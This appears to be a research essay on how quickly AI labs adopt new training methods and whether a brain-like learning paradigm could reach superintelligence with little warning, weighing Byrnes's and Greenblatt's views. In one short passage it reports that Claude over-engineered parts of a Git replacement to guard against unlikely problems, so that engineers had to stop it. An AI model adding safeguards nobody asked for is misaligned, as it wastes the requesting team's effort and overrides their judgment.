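Gradient descent needs a rule for turning gradients, which show how each parameter affects the error, into actual changes. Most labs used AdamW, which scales the step for each parameter separately according to the recent size of its gradients. Muon, which the machine-learning researcher Keller Jordan published in late 2024, treats a whole matrix of parameters at once. Any matrix of accumulated gradients M can be split into directions and strengths:

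M = U × S × Vᵀ, and Muon's step is proportional to U × Vᵀ

U and V contain the directions, and S contains their strengths. Muon drops S. If the gradients are 100 times stronger in one direction than in another, plain gradient descent moves 100 times further that way, while Muon moves about equally far in both. Muon approximates this step using only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well.

Moonshot reported in February 2025 that Muon matched AdamW's results with about half the training computation. In July it used a modified version for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Muon went from publication to use in a flagship model in about seven months, even though it is the only change in the table to the learning rule itself.

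Muon is a weak precedent for a brain-like method because it resembles one only slightly. It uses the same gradients as AdamW, computed from the same error on the same data, and a developer can swap one for the other with modest changes to the training code. Even so, Moonshot had to stop some attention scores from growing out of control, and Z.ai found that one attention design did worse under Muon until Z.ai split the matrices into smaller pieces.

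### Good fit and a long wait

A transformer needs no new parts to run some of its layers more than once. Doing so adds computation without adding parameters. Researchers at Google and the University of Amsterdam published a transformer of this kind, the Universal Transformer, in 2018. The Decoder's *Huginn* describes a 2025 research model that repeated its central block up to 64 times. The model did well in mathematics and programming for its size, but its absolute performance wasn't groundbreaking.

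Three models that run some of their layers more than once then came out within six weeks. On 16 October 2026 Nvidia published a model with four billion parameters that runs 20 of its 36 layers twice. Inkling 2 Mini, released on 20 November, runs 12 of its 24 layers three times. GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on 23 November, is the only flagship of the three. It runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, so each token takes 106 layer passes, 36% more than a single run through the network. A much smaller model had used the idea in July. The autumn releases came too close together for any of these developers to have copied another from scratch.

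Z.ai says such models performed worse than ordinary transformers given the same computation when developers trained them from scratch. The company therefore adapted GLM-5, which it had already trained, according to *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026), a Russian news report. In a controlled test with 30 billion parameters, this noticeably improved performance and took about 10% more training computation. Z.ai also claims that GLM-5.4 matches models with two to three trillion parameters, but when it announced the model, it had not published the weights or full test results, and nobody independent had checked the claim.

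Repeated layers fitted the transformer about as well as anything could, yet it took eight years for a flagship model to use them. If Z.ai is right, that's because the benefit didn't appear until someone found the right way to train them.

In over five years, no leading lab seems to have made a text diffusion model its flagship. These models start with a passage of blanks or noise and fill it in over several rounds, working on many positions at once. They can use a transformer, gradient descent and GPUs, but not next-token prediction or much of the existing serving software. Google showed an experimental version, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025, and the start-up Inception sells models of this type. We can't tell from the delay alone whether the method isn't good enough or fits the existing setup badly, which was the concern raised in *Beyond Moore's Law*.

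### The size of the gain

A rival explanation is that labs adopt a method quickly when it makes their models much better. To compare methods, Epoch AI uses the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the old method would need to match the new one. It estimated the gain for reasoning training in 2025 in four steps:

1. It collected the training compute and test scores of a family of ordinary models, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
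2. It fitted an S-shaped curve to show how scores rise with compute.
3. It took the score of a reasoning model and read off the curve how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach it.
4. It divided that amount by the compute of the ordinary model from which the reasoning model probably came.

If the curve required 90 units of compute and the ordinary model had used 10, the gain would be ninefold. Epoch found about that gain for o1 over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Across two mathematics tests and several other pairs of models, its estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

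Epoch acknowledges that its pairs of models are partly guesses. OpenAI hasn't said which model o3 started from, and the figures for Claude assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. Epoch also notes that only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had enough data for a curve, and that some test questions may have leaked into the training data.

Later models in a family improved partly because of better pretraining methods, but the curve attributes all of their improvement to compute. This overstates the effect of compute, so the estimated gain from reasoning may be too low.

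Reasoning models also write much more for each answer. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output 10 to 20 times longer, and Epoch attributes roughly half of the gain to the longer output and half to the training. If the two effects multiply, each contributes about a threefold gain to a tenfold total. The measure counts only training compute, so it leaves out the extra compute used for every answer.

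Most of the tests also favour reasoning, because their answers are easy to check. Epoch found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks for which it had pairs of models.

Epoch gives no figure for mixture-of-experts and says only that the gain from reasoning was plausibly larger. The nearest estimate is the roughly fourfold gain that Meta's researchers found in 2021, which shrank in larger runs. Meta's comparison is cleaner because Meta trained both kinds of model for the purpose, whereas Epoch had to use commercial products. Epoch's range for reasoning runs from 1 to 100, so the two figures don't prove that reasoning brought the larger gain, though it probably did on mathematics.

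The size of the gain is consistent with the difference in adoption speed between reinforcement learning for reasoning and mixture-of-experts, and it explains the long delay for repeated layers. Muon is the exception, because it reached a flagship model in seven months with only about a twofold gain.

### Cheap trials, public proof and open weights

Muon took very little compute to try. Jordan developed it in an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which a run took minutes on eight GPUs. Moonshot then tested it on a model with 16 billion parameters before using it on one with a trillion. Labs probably weigh a method's expected gain against the cost and risk of testing it, so they can adopt a method with a small gain that takes little compute to test before one with a larger gain that requires a new flagship training run.

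In the other cases too, labs mostly adopted a method faster when trying it took fewer resources. OpenAI could add reasoning to a model it already had, and DeepSeek and Z.ai could add sparse attention and repeated layers to theirs. Google and Meta would have had to commit their largest pretraining runs to mixture-of-experts, and they waited for years.

Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* shows that once weights are public, a small company can test the least expensive version of an idea without a training budget. In October 2026 the firm, based in Vilnius, ran some middle layers of two Qwen models two or three times, without retraining. It tried dozens of variations, and neither model's accuracy improved by more than chance would explain. The result rules out that version of the idea but doesn't contradict Z.ai, which did retrain.

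However, cheap trials partly depend on fit, because a lab can try a method on its existing model only if the method can use that model. Fit may therefore speed up adoption mainly by making trials cheap.

Public evidence and open weights don't fully explain how quickly labs adopted these methods. Rivals took more than a year to adopt mixture-of-experts after Google published evidence for it, but four presented reasoning models before DeepSeek released R1's weights. The first copies didn't depend on open weights, though later ones may have benefited from them.

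### Methods that left no date

These comparisons rest mostly on methods that at least one lab adopted. A method that every lab tried and rejected has no adoption date and usually no public record. We know about MiniMax's sliding-window experiments partly because the company accidentally left the code in its public release and people asked about it.

This selection problem can hide a strong effect of fit. Suppose 100 promising methods fit the transformer stack and 100 don't. Labs adopt 20 of the first group and two of the second, and each adoption takes a year. Fit would have made adoption ten times as likely, but anyone who compared only the adopted methods would conclude that it made no difference, because both groups took a year.

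The bias can also run the other way. If most methods that fit the transformer are useless and labs drop them, the few famous successes make good fit look like a better guarantee of adoption than it is. Including unfinished cases, such as text diffusion at "more than five years so far", helps a little. But nobody has a full list of what the labs tried, and closed labs conceal even their successes.

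### What further cases could decide

Including the two main changes, there are nine cases. The explanations overlap in most of them, but three conclusions are fairly safe. Fitting the transformer well isn't enough for fast adoption, because repeated layers and 16-bit numbers both fit well and took years. Public proof that a method works isn't enough either. Rivals can also copy a method quickly without open weights.

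The record can't show whether a method needs to fit the transformer to be adopted quickly. Every change in the table that reached a flagship model kept gradient descent and ran on GPUs, and any mismatches were mild enough for engineers to fix. None of the nine cases combines a poor fit with a large, publicly proven gain, so they can't separate the effect of fit from the effect of the gain.

Text diffusion could become such a case, at least in part. If someone showed that a diffusion model clearly beat the best ordinary models at the same cost, rivals would have to retrain from the start and replace much of their serving software to match it. If five of the nine labs did so within a year, the size of the gain would look more important than fit. If they waited several years, fit would explain much more of how fast reasoning spread.

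## What a brain-like method would ask of a lab

A brain-like method could give labs far more trouble than text diffusion would, or hardly any, depending on how much of the transformer stack it replaces. People use the label for at least three different things:

- **An added part.** A lab puts a component inspired by the brain into a transformer that it has already trained. SpikingBrain2.0 is an example.
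- **A new learner on GPUs.** The learning algorithm itself is new. Training has to start from random numbers, because an existing model's weights are no use as a starting point, but the method runs well enough on the chips that labs own.
- **A new learner on new chips.** The learning algorithm is new and also runs so badly on GPUs that nobody could scale it up without different hardware.

Byrnes has a new learner on GPUs in mind. Hooker's concern about local updates applies mainly to a learner that needs new chips.

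### What a lab could keep

The table covers seven assets that labs have built up around transformers. Labs kept nearly all of them when they adopted reinforcement learning for reasoning. They kept fewer when they adopted mixture-of-experts, because they mostly trained such models from scratch and rewrote much of their serving software. The answers in the column for an added part come from what developers have already done. The other two columns are conjecture, because nobody has built a large system of either kind.

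| Asset | Added part | New learner on GPUs | New learner on new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained weights | Kept | Lost, by definition | Lost, by definition |
| Text data | Kept | Probably useful, but less of an advantage | Probably useful, but less of an advantage |
| Gradient descent | Kept | Unknown | Unknown |
| Matrix-multiplication code | Mostly kept | Partly kept | Mostly lost |
| Scaling laws | Mostly kept | Lost | Lost |
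| Serving software | Mostly kept | Mostly lost if the model never stops learning | Mostly lost |
| Staff skills | Kept | Many kept | Some kept |

The most obvious requirement is training from scratch. DeepSeek needed about 19 times as many GPU hours to train V3 as to turn it into R1, so a lab that couldn't reuse its weights would have to repeat the much larger training run. It could still use its existing models to write code, set practice problems and mark answers for the new learner.

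The value of a lab's text depends on how the learner uses it. In pretraining, a language model learns to output the next token it predicts. Byrnes argues that people don't learn this way, because someone who hears a puzzling remark asks what it means instead of repeating it. A brain-like learner would presumably still read books. But by his account today's models see tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of data, and a brain-like learner should need far less, so a huge text collection would give a lab less of an advantage. The task environments that labs built for reinforcement learning might be more useful, because the learner could practise in them.

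Nobody can say yet whether the method would use gradient descent. In a February 2026 interview, Byrnes said he expects ordinary reinforcement learning on top of a better learning algorithm and world model. He declined to give details because he doesn't think the world is ready for such a system. If the method relies on multiplying large matrices, labs could keep their basic code for that but would have little use for kernels that handle attention or route tokens to experts.

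Without scaling laws, a large training run would be much more of a gamble, and the scaling laws for transformers don't apply to a different kind of learner. Byrnes points out that a well-known 2020 paper found different curves for transformers and older recurrent networks. A lab would have to train a series of small models to find the new curve. Khatri and colleagues needed more than 400,000 GPU hours to do something similar for reinforcement learning alone.

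Small models can also mislead when a method's advantage grows with compute, as the transformer's did. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most of the innovations the group tested bring small gains that are the same at any scale. Most of the past decade's improvement in pretraining efficiency came from innovations whose benefit grows with compute. Suppose a new learner needs ten times as much compute to match a transformer in the first small trial, and this disadvantage halves with each tenfold increase in compute. In a trial a thousand times larger, it would still need 25% more compute than the transformer. In one ten thousand times larger, it would need over a third less, so a lab that stopped after the thousandfold trial would abandon the better method.

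Serving software would change most if the model never stopped learning, as Byrnes expects. Current services are cheap partly because many customers share one set of weights. If the model learned separately from each customer, every customer would need at least some parameters of their own. A thousand full copies of DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits would take 671 terabytes. The problem would be much smaller if the model fitted on a single consumer GPU, or if the lab stored only the parameters that had changed.

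Staff skills are the best reason to expect a brain-like method to get started faster than transformers did. Byrnes notes that between the first large language models in 2018 and GPT-4 in 2023, companies had to build huge data centres and train many people in machine learning and in running it on thousands of chips. That work is done, and Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about computing power. But part of an engineer's skill is knowing what usually goes wrong in a particular kind of model, and much of that knowledge would not apply to a brain-like one.

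### Why Byrnes expects almost no warning

All of this assumes that labs would have time to retool after someone showed that the method worked. Byrnes doubts it. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that the next paradigm will look irrelevant until it is nearly finished. His argument has four steps:

1. A fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm exists. He thinks the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, runs more or less the same algorithm throughout. The brain's whole design has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes, and with that one design people went on to invent farming, science and computers.
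2. Language models don't have this algorithm. Most of their ability comes from imitating human text, which makes them useful early but limits how far they can go beyond what people already know.
3. A brain-like learner gets no such head start. It has to work its way up from nothing, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It will attract little money or attention until it does something that language models can't.
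4. Anything that would keep it from becoming superintelligent would also keep it from passing that test. So by the time it impresses anyone, most of the work is done.

Superintelligence here means AI that is much better and faster than people at figuring things out in essentially every field. Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence would take 0–30 person-years of research. If a hundred researchers could divide 30 person-years perfectly, they would finish in under four months. He estimates that going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take two years or less, and thinks a single training run might pass both points in the same week.

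Byrnes also expects the method to need about a thousandth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4, which would be roughly 2 × 10²² operations. If an H100 managed 400 trillion useful operations per second, ten of them would finish in about 58 days and cost roughly $28,000 to rent. DeepSeek's stated cost for V3 is 200 times as high. Byrnes himself thinks a full training run might take a couple of weeks.

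Byrnes doesn't discuss how quickly labs would copy one another, but his numbers suggest that the record of the nine labs would be hard to apply to a brain-like method. If the inventors kept the method to themselves, they could have superintelligence before any rival had a result to copy. If they published it, he thinks tens of thousands of groups would be able to train such a system, so being one of the nine labs would matter little. The delay before others copied the method would be either meaningless or a matter of weeks.

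The argument is weakest in its first step, because nobody knows how the cortex works. Byrnes acknowledges this and adds that existing theories contradict one another and have produced only toy simulations. He also concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in technologies that could be very profitable. His examples of things people could have invented much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases and a new shape of baseball bat, show that his scenario is possible but not that it is likely.

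### Greenblatt's case for a gradual arrival

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. His main objection is that a weaker version of the method would come first. He expects researchers to find a crude form of the brain's algorithm before an efficient one, and they might combine it with language models to get something useful early. Rivals could then notice and copy it.

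He agrees that the core idea may be simple but denies that this makes the work quick. He estimates that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet developers still needed many years to reach today's systems.

Greenblatt also expects the method to work first at very large scale. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone will use a very large cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research. In the scenario he imagines, an early version needs 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and researchers then have to make it more efficient.

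Past progress gives some idea of how long this could take. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a follow-up by Byrnes, collects three estimates from other writers, which imply that the compute language models need for a given result halves every six to eight months. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement takes about ten halvings, or five to seven years. A new field with many obvious improvements left to make might go faster. Byrnes expects it to, because researchers could draw on some 100,000 existing papers about how the brain works. Greenblatt considers faster progress possible but unlikely.

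The two also disagree about AlphaZero. Byrnes says it was hard to get the system to the level of a skilled player and easy to go far beyond that. Greenblatt estimates that AlphaZero gained two to four standard deviations of human playing strength for each tenfold increase in compute. He places a skilled player about two standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman system about 7.5 above it, and concludes that closing this gap of 5.5 standard deviations would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. For future AI, he expects only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top humans. If that rate held across the whole gap, closing it would take about 38,000 times as much compute.

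How fast the method moves through the human range depends heavily on how much compute it needs at first. If Byrnes is right that it could start on ten H100s, even a 38,000-fold increase might not hold up a rich lab, since the biggest companies can already afford 380,000 H100s. If Greenblatt is right that the first working version will need a huge cluster, labs will have little room to scale up, and progress will depend on better algorithms.

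Some evidence suggests that a brain-like method might need a lot of compute before it shows results. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* observes, like MIT FutureTech, that many past improvements to language models helped more at larger scale. If a brain-like method behaved similarly, the companies with the most compute would be the most likely to see it work, and a small group with ten chips might miss it. But both studies are about language models, so they are only indirect evidence about a different kind of learner.

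Another commenter argued that because natural selection improves things in small steps, each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it first appeared. If there were 20 such parts, researchers might build an expensive or fairly dim general AI with the first few and then spend years finding the rest. A third reader gave a good answer. Engineers developed the steam engine from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. Likewise, researchers copying the brain need not find its parts in the order they evolved.

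### Whether imitation could bridge the gap

Greenblatt suggests that labs could combine the new method with imitation. This matters most for how quickly they would adopt it, because if combining them worked, labs could get some value from their existing text and computing power while the new learner was still weak. He thinks a brain-like system that also imitated vast amounts of good human data would probably do better than one that learned only as people do.

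Byrnes answered with a thought experiment about a smart person called Alice. When Alice hears Bob say something strange, she may reply "Huh?" and ask what he means. Suppose surgeons installed a module in her brain that made her repeat Bob's words whenever the same situation came up. Byrnes expects that this would hinder her understanding, whereas being able to predict what Bob would say would help it. By his reasoning, a mixed system would be no better than a language model and probably worse. It also wouldn't affect his forecast, which covers only the period after the new method does something that language models can't.

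Greenblatt replied that this isn't how language models benefit from data. Training on random code from the internet makes them better at all sorts of other tasks, and he thinks people learn in a similar way but remember less. He doesn't mind whether people call this imitation or prediction, as long as human data makes the system useful sooner.

The history of computer Go supports Greenblatt's view. The first AlphaGo learned from human games before playing against itself, and it beat one of the world's best players in March 2016. DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, 19 months later. So the mixture of imitation and self-play came first, and it was impressive enough for other developers to notice. But Go is a narrow task with fixed rules, so we can't tell from it whether imitation would combine as well with a general brain-like learner.

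After looking into how language models had improved, Byrnes wrote in 2026 that he stood by the original post. In the February interview he still expected at most a year or two between obscurity and superintelligence. He stopped using the word "plateau" for language models because they keep improving in many ways, and he admitted that their abilities had gone further than he would have guessed. He now says that, without changing their weights, language models can't keep building new ideas on top of new ideas for years, as human scientists do.

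He also compared language models to aeroplanes and the next paradigm to a rocket. A heat shield for a rocket doesn't improve aeroplanes, so an aeroplane company has no reason to care about it. He thinks this is why labs dismiss research that may turn out to be important.

Byrnes's view depends on language models still getting most of their ability from imitation, a claim he defends in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026). One commenter on that post thought it safer to say only that models get their basic concepts from pretraining and that reinforcement learning then shapes them to varying degrees. If reinforcement learning contributes more than Byrnes thinks, today's models are closer to his next paradigm, and labs would have to replace less.

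Greenblatt's argument about weaker versions is better supported than Byrnes's, because every method in the record had such a version. Eric Zelikman's group published a simple form of reinforcement learning for reasoning in 2022, and researchers had been publishing mediocre models with repeated layers since 2018. But the same examples partly support Byrnes, since few people recognised how important the early versions would become. A weak brain-like learner could be public for years without any lab taking much notice of it.

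### Whether AI makes retooling cheaper

If AI systems can rewrite a lab's software in days, the losses in the table matter less. In a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing, which Willison (2026) transcribed on 11 November, co-founder Tom Brown said that moving to a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers months. He said that when Anthropic began using AMD's GPUs this year, its Mythos model had Claude running on them in three days with almost no human help, and that Claude adapted or wrote nearly all the kernels.

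Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed this, and the company was trying to sell shares. "Running" could mean anything from a first correct answer to a service as fast as the one on Nvidia's chips. Bugs can also surface long after a port is finished. Willison recalls that in 2025 Anthropic reported faults that affected only its service on Google's TPUs. Still, the company had several earlier ports to compare this one with, so even a much weaker version of the claim would mean a large saving.

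Anthropic has also replaced other infrastructure quickly. According to Willison, a team of seven built a substitute for Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code, and the company moved to it within five months. Claude uses the new system heavily, and engineers also relied on AI to review it. They still had to stop Claude from over-engineering parts of it to guard against unlikely problems.

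Porting a model is much easier than proving that a new learning algorithm works. The old version gives the right answers, so an AI system can compare each new kernel's output with the original's, see the error in seconds and try again. The lab also knows in advance that a working port will be valuable. A new algorithm has no reference version, so if it learns badly, finding out why can take a long training run. MiniMax couldn't reliably tell whether linear attention worked, even with a finished model to compare.

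After a public proof, though, copying becomes more like porting, because rivals would know that the method works and would have published results to aim for. AI help should therefore shorten the copying and spread lags for a new learner that runs on GPUs, perhaps by a lot. If the learner needs new chips, AI would speed up the software and some of the design work, but a factory would still have to make the chips.

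AI might also shorten the search for the algorithm itself. Byrnes doubts this and expects language models to remain useful research tools, like Google or a good code editor. In *Foom & Doom 1* he cites a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as something valuable that nobody had found despite a million-dollar prize. On 20 November 2026 Willison quoted the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who believes that he and Claude have proved it. If the proof holds, Byrnes's low expectations of language models look much less secure. But Alpöge says they have also written the proof in a form that a computer can check, and no such check exists for a new theory of learning.

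Labs may also give their AI systems the wrong goal. Brown told investors that Anthropic looks for "compute multipliers", improvements that let it train an equally capable model with less compute, and that Claude will eventually find these by itself. An automated search that judges every idea by how much it improves the current model would favour additions to that model. The search could easily miss a new learner that performs worse than a transformer until the learner is nearly complete.

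### Unproven learning methods inside the labs

Labs do study other ways of learning, but most of what they publish is small-scale. The best recent example is Nested Learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google presented in November 2025. In an ordinary language model, attention reacts to every new token, while the parameters stay fixed once training ends. Nested Learning adds parts that keep updating at speeds between these two, so that the model can hold on to new information for longer. The team cites the brain as an inspiration, since its processes also run at different speeds.

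Google tested the idea in Hope, a model with up to 1.3 billion parameters, and reported better results than a transformer of similar size. DeepSeek-V3 is about 500 times as large. Hope uses gradient descent and learns to predict text, so it is closer to a part added to an existing model than to the kind of learner Byrnes describes, although Google trained its test models from scratch.

Google has also tried methods that are much closer to a new learning algorithm. In 2018 a group from DeepMind, Google and the University of Toronto tested several biologically more realistic alternatives to backpropagation and found that they did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, proposed the forward-forward algorithm, in which each layer adjusts its own parameters to respond strongly to real data and weakly to fake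 data. It was somewhat slower than backpropagation and did slightly worse on some small problems. Hinton thought it might suit low-power analogue chips, so it could become a method that needs new hardware.

LeCun worked for years at Meta on JEPA, a family of models he is now developing at his own company. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, describes his designs as loosely brain-inspired. A language model predicts the next token, whereas a JEPA model compresses its input into a more abstract form that leaves out unimportant detail, and makes its predictions in that form. Existing JEPA models still use gradient descent and GPUs, but a lab couldn't produce one by adding a part to its chatbot.

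This evidence means that some labs have employed people who could quickly understand an outside breakthrough, which would shorten the time needed to copy it. It doesn't show any lab preparing to replace language models, though closed labs may be running larger experiments that they don't publish.

### The three lags in each case

The table gives rough estimates of the lags. The estimates for an added part are the range of past cases, and the others are guesses based on the nearest comparisons.

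| | Invention lag | Copying lag | Spread lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added part | Seven months to eight years | Two to five months | Three months to more than a year |
| New learner on GPUs | Unknown | Six to 18 months, or weeks if training is very cheap | One to three years |
| New learner on new chips | Unknown | Three to four years, or less if rivals can buy the same chips | Longer than the copying lag, by an unknown amount |

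The invention lag for an added part ranges from seven months for Muon to eight years for repeated layers. Rivals copied reasoning models in 65 days, DeepSeek's sparse attention in 135 days and mixture-of-experts in about five months. Sparse attention is at the long end of the spread lag, and SpikingBrain2.0 would probably be near that end too, because it mainly saves computing power.

The closest comparison for a new learner on GPUs is Meta's nine-month rebuild before Muse Spark. Meta was still building a transformer, so a lab replacing the learning algorithm might well need longer. It could also need less time, because Meta had no rival's breakthrough forcing it to start over and had less AI help than labs have now. Mistral took 141 days after R1 to do an easier job, so six months seems a reasonable lower end unless training is as cheap as Byrnes expects. The estimate for the spread lag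 is less certain. Its upper end is close to the 37 months that mixture-of-experts took to reach five confirmed flagships after Google's GLaM.

For a learner that runs on new chips, the estimate adds two periods: Hooker's two to three years to develop a chip, and the year or so between Nvidia's first 8-bit and 4-bit training chips and the first flagship models that used them. That estimate could be much too long, because a public proof at scale would mean that somebody already had enough of the chips. If the chips came from an outside supplier, rivals could order the same ones, and the wait would depend on how many the supplier could make.

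The record is least useful for estimating the invention lag of a new learner, because we don't know whether that lag has begun. The main idea may not exist yet, or it may have been in an obscure paper for years, unnoticed.

Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive while the developers are still testing the system, before they have released anything. If he is right, there might never be a release from which to measure how long other labs take to copy the method.
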